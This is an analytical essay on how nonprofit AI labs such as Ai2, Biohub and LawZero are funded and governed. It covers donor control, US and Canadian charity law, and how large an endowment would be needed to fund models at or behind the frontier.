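Ai2 was catching up with closed models through 2025, but its distance from open-weight models of the same size hardly changed. Then it stopped releasing large general models. A year later, OLMo 3.1 is still its best model, and a closed model first reached the same GPQA score thirty months ago. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74% on Humanity's Last Exam using tools.

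Open-weight developers have kept up much better. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news digest, summarises a report by the model-sharing site Hugging Face that found open models were two to five months behind the closed frontier and cost about a tenth as much. The leading open models come mostly from Chinese companies and are far larger than anything Ai2 has trained. Developers can therefore publish a model's weights and stay near the frontier, but none has yet done so while also publishing the data.

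Even among fully open models, OLMo 3.1 didn't have the top score on every benchmark. In Ai2's own tests, K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, scored 64.0% on GPQA, 6.5 points higher than OLMo 3.1.

Ai2 may try again to approach the frontier. In October, *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) announced new training software and called it one of the main systems behind "the next generation of Olmo". The software is for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token and so cost less to train and run than other models of the same size. Ai2 designed it for models with up to about a trillion parameters, thirty times as many as OLMo 3.1.

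### Influential, but far from the frontier

When Lambert left Ai2 in June 2026, he wrote that its work had been influential despite "obviously being far from the frontier in performance", even compared with other models of the same size. He added that fully open recipes for post-training were "about as far behind as they ever have been & falling further behind". Companies were quickly getting better at training agents and at new ways of using one model to teach another, and nobody was publishing complete instructions for either.

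This is harsher than Lambert's assessment at OLMo 3's release, when he wrote that its reasoning models were within one or two points of Qwen 3 overall. Both can be true, because Qwen 3 was already seven months old and other developers had kept improving their models. He also said then that fully open models needed to be competitive, not copies of what had come out 6 to 12 months before. By the estimate above, OLMo 3.1's lag fell within that range. Lambert was about to start another nonprofit for open research, so he had a reason to say the field needed help, but he had just as much reason to praise models he had spent two years building.

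Lambert now sees Ai2's best work as infrastructure for other researchers, and there is decent evidence that they use it. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, included the Tülu 3 dataset in its model-training service. Artificial Analysis uses IFBench to compare companies' models. Ai2 says the Danish Foundation Models project builds on its method for combining models without sharing sensitive data. Ai2 also lists studies in which outsiders used its models and data to find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and copied passages from books. *Nature* published Ai2's method for making language models work directly on bytes, the units in which computers store text.

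These examples come mostly from Ai2 and its former staff, who would naturally pick the good ones. They also don't show how many people choose OLMo over Qwen. Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model from 2026 collected more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, which is a crude sign that Qwen is very popular.

Ai2's newest language models are plainly meant as infrastructure. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five models, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers who want to study how models learn. Ai2 released them on November 30, 2026, with 1,707 checkpoints, so a researcher can find roughly when in training a model learned to do arithmetic, or restart from that point with different data. The smallest model takes about a day to train on eight chips. The largest averages 56.5 on Ai2's tests, almost the same as SmolLM3, a slightly larger open model trained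 on twice as much text. On December 1, Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion parameters.

A university laboratory loses little by studying a model that is a year or two old. A lag that long could hurt LawZero much more, because its overseer would have to keep up with companies' newest agents. Openness would let outsiders check the overseer but wouldn't make it more capable.

### Where Ai2 claims to lead

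Ai2's boldest recent claim is that its model with 8 billion parameters beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 11 of 13 visual abilities useful for robots, such as estimating how far away an object is, telling which way a surface faces and finding the same point in pictures taken from different angles. The model belongs to the third generation of Molmo, Ai2's family of models for images and video, which *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) introduced on December 3. The comparison is based on Ai2's figures, according to 智东西's *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

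If this result holds up, it is impressive for a model that runs on one good graphics card. But Ai2 chose the 13 abilities and ran the tests, and it had trained Molmo 3 specifically for this kind of task. OpenAI had also released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the month before. Molmo 3 was not fully open on its first day, because Ai2 had not yet posted the training code.

Ai2's climate work is harder to judge. Google is a partner in its newest climate project, NeuralGCM+, so even a great success would be shared. Ai2 announced the project only in November, and it has no results yet.

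Ai2's satellite models are its strongest case for being close to the frontier. Ai2's *OlmoEarth v1.3* describes a model, released in October 2026, that converts a year of satellite radar and camera images into a list of 128 numbers for each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface. Squares with similar crops, forests or buildings get similar numbers. Someone mapping illegal gold mines in Peru can then label a few known examples and use a small program to find the rest, without downloading the images or renting powerful chips.

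Google DeepMind announced OlmoEarth's obvious rival, a model that does much the same thing, in *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (July 2025). Ai2 compared the two models and a third, Tessera v2, on 27 tests across six continents. OlmoEarth came first on 20, and on 18 when it used only half of its numbers.

Ai2 ran these tests too and designed at least one of them, a new benchmark for tropical crops. AlphaEarth was fifteen months old by then, so OlmoEarth would also have to beat Google's next version before this counted as sustained leading-edge work. But OlmoEarth won 20 of the 27 tests, a wide margin, and Ai2 has released the weights, data and code, so Google can check the result.

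Google's money gave it little advantage here. Ai2 estimates that the final training run for OlmoEarth v1.3 would cost about $2,720 on rented chips, roughly a thousandth of the cost of OLMo 3 and less than a fifth that of the first OlmoEarth. At that price, Ai2 can afford to try many ideas and discard most of them, as the big companies do with language models.

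## Can donors be kept from steering an institute they pay for?

Whether Ai2 builds another large OLMo may depend on what the Fund wants to pay for. Many donor-funded institutes are in a similar position, and charity law does little to help them. It restricts donors from taking money back out of a charity but mostly leaves them free to influence what the charity does. A lab that wants more independence has to write it into its bylaws and funding agreements, preferably before it has a large staff whose salaries depend on the donor.

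Biohub, a research institute, is a useful test case. It is well funded and does serious science, and its donors, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, a physician, have kept nearly every means of controlling it.

### How a funder steers

The most direct way for a donor to steer an institute is to choose its directors, which doesn't require holding many seats. Siviq's *Chan Zuckerberg Biohub Inc*, a copy of the institute's tax return for 2024, lists Zuckerberg and Chan as two of ten directors, but their company, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative LLC, designates all ten. The return lists six as independent, which on this form mainly means that they take no pay from the charity and do no significant business with it, so a director chosen by the donor can still qualify.

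An institute can protect itself with a bylaw that lets donors appoint few or no directors and that nobody can change without outside consent. Wellcome has a rule of this kind. But if an institute has no money of its own, directors who outvote the donor may be unable to pay the staff.

Some funders also insist on approving the annual budget, which lets them stop a project without dismissing anyone. A multi-year grant of core funding with fixed payment dates leaves the budget to the board. But the funder will still read the accounts, and as the grant nears its end, the directors will start to consider what spending the funder would like to see.

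Donors can steer an institute by restricting their gifts, and this is easy to miss. In 2023 the couple's private foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation, gave Biohub $21 million for computer hardware to apply AI to biomedical research, according to Grantable's *Chan Zuckerberg Biohub Inc*. The foundation's tax filing for 2024, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, lists another $128 million for Biohub and its branches. Only $25.6 million of that was for general operations. The foundation called the rest "core support" but divided it between named branches, so on paper, at least, the donors decided how much each one got. The amounts included $60 million for San Francisco, $18 million for Chicago and $12 million for New York.

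A gift agreement can name a second purpose in case the first one fails, or let the board redirect the money after a few years. American courts can also change a restriction that has become impractical, but they usually won't do so just because the scientists have had a better idea.

An AI lab's independence depends heavily on who controls its computers. In 2024 the couple's foundation, rather than Biohub, paid the cloud company CoreWeave $20.6 million for clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. The foundation's best-paid employee was a senior director of AI. A lab that relies on a donor's contract for its computing could suddenly lose the ability to train models, even if it had an excellent board. The lab would be safer if it leased or owned the chips itself and had the money for them in advance. But chips go out of date within a few years, and the lab would then have to ask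 someone to pay for new ones.

Finally, a funder can refuse to renew its support. Only an endowment fully protects against this. The next best protection is a signed, unconditional pledge with a long notice period, like the two years of support that HHMI gives investigators whose appointments it ends.

Biohub's pledges look firmer than Arc's. At the end of 2024 its assets included $1.2 billion in pledges and grants not yet received, enough for more than eight years at that year's spending. It had cash and savings for about one year. Because Biohub counts these pledges as assets, they are presumably unconditional, and it could probably enforce them in court. But its directors, whom the donors' company chooses, would have to bring the case. If they did nothing, the state attorney general might intervene, as Delaware's did at HHMI.

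### What US law does about a dominant donor

US tax law discourages charities from relying on one donor through the public support test. IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes two versions, of which the relevant one for a lab living on donations generally requires at least a third of its support over five years to come from the public. A large gift counts only in part. Public Counsel (2025), a public-interest law firm, explains that a gift from a person, company or private foundation counts only up to 2% of the charity's total support, while grants from governments and publicly supported charities generally count in full. In simplified form,

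*public share* = (*government and public-charity grants* + sum of min(*gift*, 2% of *total*)) / *total*

Suppose a lab receives $500 million over five years, so at most $10 million from each donor counts as public support. If the founder gives $400 million and twenty other people give $5 million each, only $110 million counts, or 22%, and the lab fails the main test. It may still qualify under an alternative test that requires at least 10% public support and evidence that it operates like a publicly supported charity. A board that represents the public rather than a few donors counts in its favour.

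If the founder instead gives $340 million and the government gives the other $160 million, the public share is 34% and the lab passes outright, even though one person supplied 68% of its money. Without any grants from governments or public charities, the lab would need at least 17 donors to pass. The test therefore encourages a lab to find more sources of money, but it doesn't stop the largest funder from having most of the influence.

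A charity that fails both versions of the test becomes a private foundation. It pays a 1.39% tax on its investment income, must meet minimum spending rules and can own only limited stakes in businesses. A strict ban on self-dealing also covers most sales, loans and leases between the foundation and its main donors, their families or companies they control. These rules are a nuisance, but a research institute can operate under them. Ai2 filed its tax returns as a private foundation while spending well over $100 million a year.

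None of this prevents a donor from running the foundation. Zuckerberg is the only trustee named in the filing of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation, which had $7.5 billion in assets at the end of 2024. Hughes held the same position at HHMI but was much less active in it.

Biohub would probably fail the public support test, but it doesn't have to pass because it is a medical research organization, like HHMI. Grantable found $277.4 million in grants to Biohub's main charity between 2020 and 2024, 93% of it from the couple's foundation. If these grants were Biohub's only support, about 8.5% of that support would count as public, which is too little even for the alternative test.

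### What Canadian law does

If LawZero uses the federal form of nonprofit corporation, which would be the natural choice for a lab with national and international backing, its legal members elect the directors and can remove any of them by a simple majority vote. Those members may be a large association, the founder alone, or the directors themselves, in which case the board appoints itself, as Wellcome's does.

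Egon Zehnder, a recruitment firm, helped LawZero choose its first directors. That gives some protection against a founder who would rather pick friends. A list of LawZero's members would be more informative, because the members could dismiss the directors.

Canadian federal law requires nonprofits that get more than C$10,000 a year in government grants or donations from outsiders to have at least three directors, at least two of whom are not officers or employees. If such a nonprofit closes, its remaining property has to go to charities or similar bodies. These rules make it hard for insiders to take the assets, but a donor could easily comply with them while choosing all the directors.

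Registering as a charity would bring a stricter rule. Canadian tax law generally requires most directors of an operating charity to be at arm's length from one another. Relatives and people who act together don't count as being at arm's length. Anyone who gave more than half of the charity's capital may not control it. A charity that breaks these rules can still exist, but as a private foundation with tighter limits on its activities. The Canadian test depends on who has control, while the US test is mostly based on donations. The Canadian rule exempts the federal and provincial governments and doesn't apply to a nonprofit without charity status.

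Charity status could also affect what LawZero's American funders ask for. A US private foundation that gives to an organisation without US charity status must either establish that the organisation is equivalent to a US public charity or supervise the grant. Equivalence is easier to establish for a registered Canadian charity. Supervision requires regular reports and a written agreement on how the recipient will use the money. These requirements protect charitable money from misuse, but they make a foundation less likely to give core funding.

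### Biohub turns to AI

Zuckerberg and Chan set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015 to support several causes. Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025) describes it as long known for funding education and housing. On November 6, 2025, they announced that most of their resources would go to Biohub, which would concentrate on combining AI with biology. In *An update from our founders*, they wrote, "We're going all in on AI-powered biology for our next chapter."

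The change was less sudden than it sounds. Biohub had been collecting data on human cells for years, the foundation had already paid for AI hardware, and in 2024 Biohub received more than half of the foundation's grants. But the couple also hired scientific leaders from outside. The team from EvolutionaryScale, which built language models for proteins, joined Biohub, and the company's chief scientist, Alex Rives, became head of science for the whole institute. He was made responsible for a strategy covering laboratory experiments and data as well as AI (Biohub, 2025). Reuters called the deal an acquisition (Singh, 2026).

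Biohub also plans to have 10,000 GPUs by 2028, ten times as many as it had in 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, running that many all year would cost

10,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $175 million

That is more than the $142 million Biohub spent in total in 2024. Owning the chips may lower the running costs, but Biohub would have to buy them first. Either way, the plan makes Biohub more dependent on future gifts. The couple have pledged to give away 99% of their Meta shares during their lifetimes, mainly through Biohub, so what it can eventually afford depends heavily on the share price of one company, as Wellcome's grants once did.

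Two donors changed the direction of a large institute, and under its rules nobody else could stop them. Nothing suggests that the change was bad for science, and the new team's ESMFold2 is one of the best open protein models.

### Who is paying the $1.8 billion?

In April 2026 Biohub started the Virtual Biology Initiative, a five-year effort to collect the data needed for AI models of human cells. On October 7 it announced that total commitments had reached $1.8 billion. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) gives the amounts that make up this total.

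| Source | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | Committed in April: $400 million for new measuring technology and $100 million for research outside Biohub |
| US Department of Energy | more than $500 million | Announced in October: laboratory work, modelling and computing over five years |
| NIH | more than $500 million | Past federal spending on datasets that NIH will contribute |
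| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million | Announced in October, with no split between the companies |

About $1.3 billion is for future work, and only $800 million of that was new in October. The rest of the headline figure is money the US government had already spent. NIH's datasets are useful, and converting them to a common format will take real effort, but they can't be spent on new experiments. It is also unclear how much of the Department of Energy's share is additional money, since the department will partly use supercomputers and laboratories it already has.

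Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push* that commercial funders will have exclusive access to the data for a year before it becomes public. Rives said that companies needed "some incentive" to take part. The government-funded work will carry no such restriction, according to *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

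A one-year delay is long in a field where outsiders rebuilt AlphaFold 3 within months. The Wellcome Sanger Institute, another participant in the initiative, once followed a 24-hour rule for releasing human genome data. But the delay affects only data that companies pay for, and they are providing less than a quarter of the future funding. Academics may well prefer getting that data a year late to not getting it at all.

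Meta's involvement is more awkward. Zuckerberg runs Meta and holds a majority of its shareholder votes, and his other company appoints the board of Biohub, which will give Meta early access. If Biohub were a private foundation, the ban on self-dealing might well have ruled out the arrangement. As a medical research organization, it may generally deal with insiders as long as they don't get more than they pay for. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic are also paying for early access, which suggests that the terms weren't designed just for Meta.

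Biohub's conflict-of-interest policy requires directors to disclose their interests and stay out of any decision that affects them, leaving it to directors without a conflict. That should keep Zuckerberg from voting on terms that involve Meta, but Zuckerberg's company appointed the directors who would vote instead.

Nonprofit Quarterly raised a similar worry about patents. It quoted a clause that gave Biohub exclusive ownership of its intellectual property and the freedom to decide whether to patent or license it. The article suggested that the couple had chosen an LLC partly for this kind of control. An LLC is an ordinary company form that faces far less public scrutiny than a charity.

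### Is donor control sometimes better?

People who give billions often want to stay in charge, and they have some good arguments. One is that a donor can act quickly, while a committee of eminent scientists might spend a year writing a strategy. Within a year of announcing its new direction, Biohub had brought in an AI team, released a leading protein model, committed $500 million to data and recruited two federal agencies and three companies.

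An independent board can also act quickly. Wellcome's governors responded to Celera within a day, and HHMI announced its AI programme more than a year before Biohub turned to AI. Speed seems to depend more on already having the money than on who appoints the directors.

A harder argument to answer is that a living donor can add money. Biohub's net assets fell from $577 million at the end of 2016 to $253 million at the end of 2022, enough for less than three years of spending at the 2022 rate. In 2023 its revenue jumped to $1.29 billion, most of it evidently from a new pledge. An endowed institute has no donor to ask for more, even if the cost of its research rises tenfold. Because AI costs have risen very quickly, an AI lab may reasonably accept some donor control in exchange for a chance of more money.

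Donors who can replace the directors can also correct a failing institute quickly. This is hard to do when the board appoints its own members, as Wellcome's does. Regulators will step in if such a board steals or breaks its own rules, but not if the institute's research becomes dull. Outside scientific reviews are only a partial remedy, because the board can ignore them.

But a donor can also use the same power on an institute that is doing well, or fail to use it when it is needed. Hughes had complete control of HHMI for more than twenty years and let it do very little. Biohub's donors are attentive now, but the right to appoint Biohub's directors belongs to a company, so whoever controls that company after them will hold that right.

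As a compromise, a donor could appoint a third of the directors, with universities and scientific academies choosing the rest, or could appoint a majority for the first ten years and none after that. The second arrangement would let the donor correct mistakes in the years when a new lab is most likely to make them, and the lab would know when the donor's control would end. Neither arrangement would force the donor to keep giving, so the lab would still need reserves for the year when the appointments run out.

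### Are governments safer?

LawZero wanted to be insulated from governments, but two governments have offered most of its money. Accepting it is more reasonable than it seems, because governments don't usually hire away a lab's best researchers to build a rival product, and public auditors and courts limit what ministers can do with a grant. Having two governments as funders should also help, since an election in one country needn't change policy in the other.

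Government funding can still end abruptly. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled thousands of NIH and National Science Foundation grants, and some researchers recovered their money only by going to court. In Canada, even a signed multi-year agreement doesn't guarantee federal payments, because Parliament must approve the money each year. Canadian departments also often pay for research through contributions, which come with conditions and audits, instead of simpler grants.

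Governments also have their own interests in AI. Canada and Germany want strong domestic industries, and they announced their cooperation as a "Sovereign Technology Alliance". If LawZero found that a Canadian company's agents were unsafe, or that a German ministry had bought agents nobody could oversee, the finding would embarrass its main funders. LawZero might publish it anyway, but its directors would know they were risking future payments, just as they would with a private donor.

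Control of the planned computing facility will be important to LawZero's independence. If LawZero owns the facility, or has a long lease that neither government can cancel, it will be able to keep working for a while after a dispute with a funder. If the facility belongs to a government or a company under government contract, LawZero will depend on that government for computing, as Biohub depended on the couple's foundation when the foundation paid CoreWeave.

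Governments can choose to give up control of the money they grant. In 1997 Canada created the Canada Foundation for Innovation, an independent nonprofit that pays for research equipment, and gave it C$800 million up front, so later ministers could not take the money back in the annual budget. Canada's auditor general objected that such foundations put public money beyond Parliament's reach. That is a fair complaint in a democracy, but LawZero would need its funding to be protected in the same way.

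## How large an endowment would a frontier AI lab need?

A lab that cost US$1 billion a year would need an endowment of about $25 billion to run indefinitely, nearly as much as HHMI has. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) put Anthropic's operating expenses at $17.5 billion for the three months to September 2026, or $1 billion every five or six days. No charity could match that spending. But the leading companies spend much of their money on being first and on serving customers, and a nonprofit might not need to do either.

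### What an endowment can pay for

For an endowment that is meant to last,

*capital* = *yearly cost* / *payout rate*

At a 4% payout, spending $1 billion a year requires an endowment of $25 billion ($1 billion / 0.04). At 5% it requires $20 billion, and at 3.5% nearly $29 billion.

The table applies the same formula in reverse to four existing sums. It converts Wellcome's net assets at an assumed $1.34 to the pound. The last column shows each sum spent down in five equal yearly payments, with the remaining money earning 5%.

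| Fund | Capital | Yearly spending at 4% | Yearly spending over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | $48 billion | $1.9 billion | $11 billion |
| HHMI | $27.6 billion | $1.1 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Fund for Science and Technology | $3.1 billion | $124 million | $720 million |
| A fund the size of Arc's original pledges | $650 million | $26 million | $150 million |

HHMI and Wellcome could each pay for a $1 billion lab, but HHMI would have to stop nearly everything else it does. The $650 million fund would support about a hundred researchers at $250,000 each, with nothing left for compute.

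### When costs grow faster than investments

A 4% payout is sustainable only if the lab's costs rise about as fast as other prices. If the investments return *r* a year and costs grow by *g*, the capital needed is

*capital* = *next year's cost* / (*r* − *g*)

With a 7% annual return, the endowment would need to be $25 billion if costs grow by 3% a year and $50 billion if they grow by 5%. If costs grow by 7% or more, no endowment is large enough to last forever.

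Frontier AI costs have been growing much faster than that. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from a research group that tracks the industry, shows compute spending growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A lab that wants to keep pace therefore can't expect its endowment to be permanent, and would do better to plan to spend it down.

Suppose its costs start at $1 billion and double every year, which is modest by comparison. Over *n* years it spends

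*total* = $1 billion × (2ⁿ − 1)

Over five years, that adds up to $31 billion (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). More than half falls in the last year, and a sixth year would cost $32 billion, more than the first five together. Investment returns would help only a little. If the unspent money earned 5% and the lab paid each year's costs at the start of that year, it would still need about $27 billion at the outset. The $25 billion endowment, which was meant to be permanent, would run out in the fifth year.

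The five-year total depends heavily on how fast costs grow. It would be $121 billion if costs tripled each year, as OpenAI's compute spending has, and $341 billion if they quadrupled.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives a breakdown from accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's spending for the same year from press reports, and warns that the estimate is somewhat speculative.

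| 2025 spending | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.2 billion | $4.1 billion (compute only) |
| Serving customers | $7.5 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $5.7 billion | included below |
| Staff and other costs | $1.6 billion, excluding research staff | $2.9 billion |
| Total | $34.0 billion | $9.7 billion |

OpenAI's research figure presumably includes researchers' pay, but $10.6 billion of it went to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing. Neither company's figures separate the final training of a model from the experiments before it.

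Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of it went on research, and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. If two-thirds of that was for research, Anthropic was spending on research compute at an annual rate of about $27 billion.

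Giving up its customers would have saved OpenAI almost nothing overall in 2025. It would have avoided $13.2 billion in costs, including sales and marketing, but lost the $13.1 billion its customers paid. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, only about half a billion less than its expenses. A nonprofit that doesn't sell anything would have lower expenses, but donors would have to cover all of them.

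A lab that lives on one-year grants may also pay more for the same chips, because it can hardly sign a five-year contract for them. About $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute was on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones, according to the company's filing (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). An endowed lab can sign long contracts, so an endowment would make its compute both cheaper and more secure.

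### The billion dollars that OpenAI didn't get

OpenAI once tried to fund frontier research with donations. When it launched in December 2015, it announced that backers including Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel had committed $1 billion, and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations, 13% of the $1 billion it had announced, including less than $45 million from Musk. The founders had first thought of raising $100 million. In an email that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk urged them to announce a much bigger number so that they wouldn't sound hopeless, and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. Musk left the board in 2018, and the following year OpenAI's new for-profit arm raised $1 billion from Microsoft.

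So the pledge was partly a way of getting attention, and OpenAI never owned the money. Full payment might not have kept it a pure nonprofit for long, since OpenAI says its leaders had realised by 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. A billion dollars might have delayed the search for investors by a few years.

Investors have since provided far more money. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. In November the company filed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At those prices it would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, which is more than Wellcome's total assets.

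### Could a lab do it for much less?

The best evidence for a cheaper route comes from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, reported a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training.

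An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that speed. Then 10²⁶ operations take

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million. A cluster of 29,000 chips could finish in 100 days.

A new lab would probably do worse at first. Scaling the cost of OLMo 3 up to 10²⁶ operations gives about $250 million. Newer chips would lower the cost, so $100 million to $250 million seems reasonable. HHMI could pay that every year out of its ordinary budget.

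But Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so a few could be much bigger. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, argued in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more compute. Nesov guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the first Fable 5 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a model Anthropic might start training in 2027. At the same prices, those runs would cost about $420 million and $2.1 billion. Nesov also thinks some smaller Claude models may have learned partly from a larger one. If so, the cost of a smaller model's own training run understates the full cost of making it.

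A lab can save much more by arriving late. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale of capability, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls to about a sixth each year, even on the same chips:

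*cost after t years* = *cost today* / 6ᵗ

| Capability to match | Cost today | One year late | Two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that took 10²⁶ operations | $140 million | $23 million | $4 million |
| A model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations | $420 million | $70 million | $12 million |

Efficiency gains are hard to measure and differ between tasks. If the true rate were threefold a year, the first model would still cost $47 million one year late and $16 million two years late.

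One real case fits the sixfold annual fall in cost well. OLMo 3.1, which cost about $3 million, matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a science test eighteen months later. At that rate, Sonnet should have cost about $44 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that it had cost a few tens of millions. The match is partly luck, since it rests on one test and OLMo had learned from other companies' models.

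These prices are for catching up once with a model that already exists. To stay one year behind, a lab has to catch up again every year, and each new target costs more than the last. If the leaders double their training budgets each year, the lab has to double its own too, though from a much lower starting point.

A latecomer can also only use improvements it knows about, as academics found when Isomorphic kept its protein system secret. Leading AI companies publish few of their training methods. If better algorithms explain most recent progress, as Kaplan believes, then a nonprofit with enough chips but no access to those algorithms could still fall well short of the frontier.

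### The cost of finding out what works

Companies find better algorithms by running experiments, and most of the research money seems to go to these. Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, since research made up more than half of the total. If it had trained ten models in those six months, each using the full 10²⁶ operations, they would have cost about $1.4 billion at the prices above, less than a third of the research spending. The rest would have gone to experiments, failed runs, larger models and other research uses.

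Kaplan makes a similar point, calling compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research even though a typical training run uses less of it than people thought. If a donor gave a lab $140 million based on that figure alone, the lab could pay for the last step of the process but couldn't afford the earlier ones.

AI agents add a cost that hardly existed two years ago. If each researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, that comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, more than twice the $250,000 assumed earlier for an employee's pay and overheads. For 200 researchers, the total would be $120 million a year.

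In return, the agents do a growing share of the work. By September 2026, OpenAI was getting 3.1 days of work from agents for each day a person worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A lab that saved money by going without agents would compete with labs whose researchers each have the equivalent of several assistants.

OpenAI pays less than the list price because it runs the models on its own computers. A nonprofit would have to buy agents from a competitor at closer to that price, or run open-weight models itself, which would cost less but provide weaker agents. The companies' terms of service also restrict using their models to build competing ones. And the bill may rise quickly. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. That can't continue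 for long, but three more doublings would raise the assumed $600,000 a year to $4.8 million.

If AI agents can eventually design and run good experiments, a nonprofit lab that can't hire enough experts might rent agents instead. But the lab would then depend even more on how much compute it could buy, and compute is where companies have their largest advantage.

### What each budget would buy

A rough budget for a lab one year behind the frontier might look like this:

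- $70 million to match last year's best model, taking the larger of the two models above
- $210 million for experiments, or three times the cost of the final run
- $75 million for 300 staff at $250,000 each
- $120 million for the agents of 200 researchers, at the assumed $600,000 each

The total is $475 million a year. The multiple for experiments is a guess, though fairly cautious given Anthropic's figures. The pay is low for people Microsoft or Anthropic might want to hire.

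Two Chinese companies provide a check, because they published detailed accounts before selling shares in January 2026. From these accounts, Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half. Excluding the computing used to serve customers, they spent at yearly rates of about $370 million and $610 million. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Z.ai has probably raised its spending since 2025, and the gap may differ in other subjects. Still, about half a billion dollars a year seems to be the right order of magnitude.

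The table's figure for a frontier lab is the estimated cost of Anthropic's research compute in late 2026, plus about $3 billion for staff. It leaves out the cost of serving customers. The fourth column assumes that costs double every year and that unspent money earns nothing.

| What the lab aims for | First-year budget | Endowment at 4% | Five-year spend-down | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
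| A leading model for one scientific field | $50 million | $1.25 billion | $1.6 billion | Arc's and Ai2's models for biology and satellite images |
| A general model about 18 months behind | $150 million | $3.75 billion | $4.7 billion | Ai2 in 2024 |
| A general model about a year behind | $500 million | $12.5 billion | $15.5 billion | MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025 |
| The frontier | $30 billion | $750 billion | $930 billion | Anthropic's research in late 2026 |

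HHMI and Wellcome together have about $75 billion, which could fund a frontier lab for less than two years at those rates of growth. Either alone could fund general models a year behind the frontier for at least five years, as could each of more than a hundred of the world's richest people.

The $50 million budget for a specialised model is the least likely to double every year. Ai2's satellite model, for example, has become much cheaper to train since its first version. If the budget stayed flat, it would total $250 million over five years, a little more than the most that Canada and Germany have offered LawZero. That offer would fund a lab one year behind the frontier for about five months.
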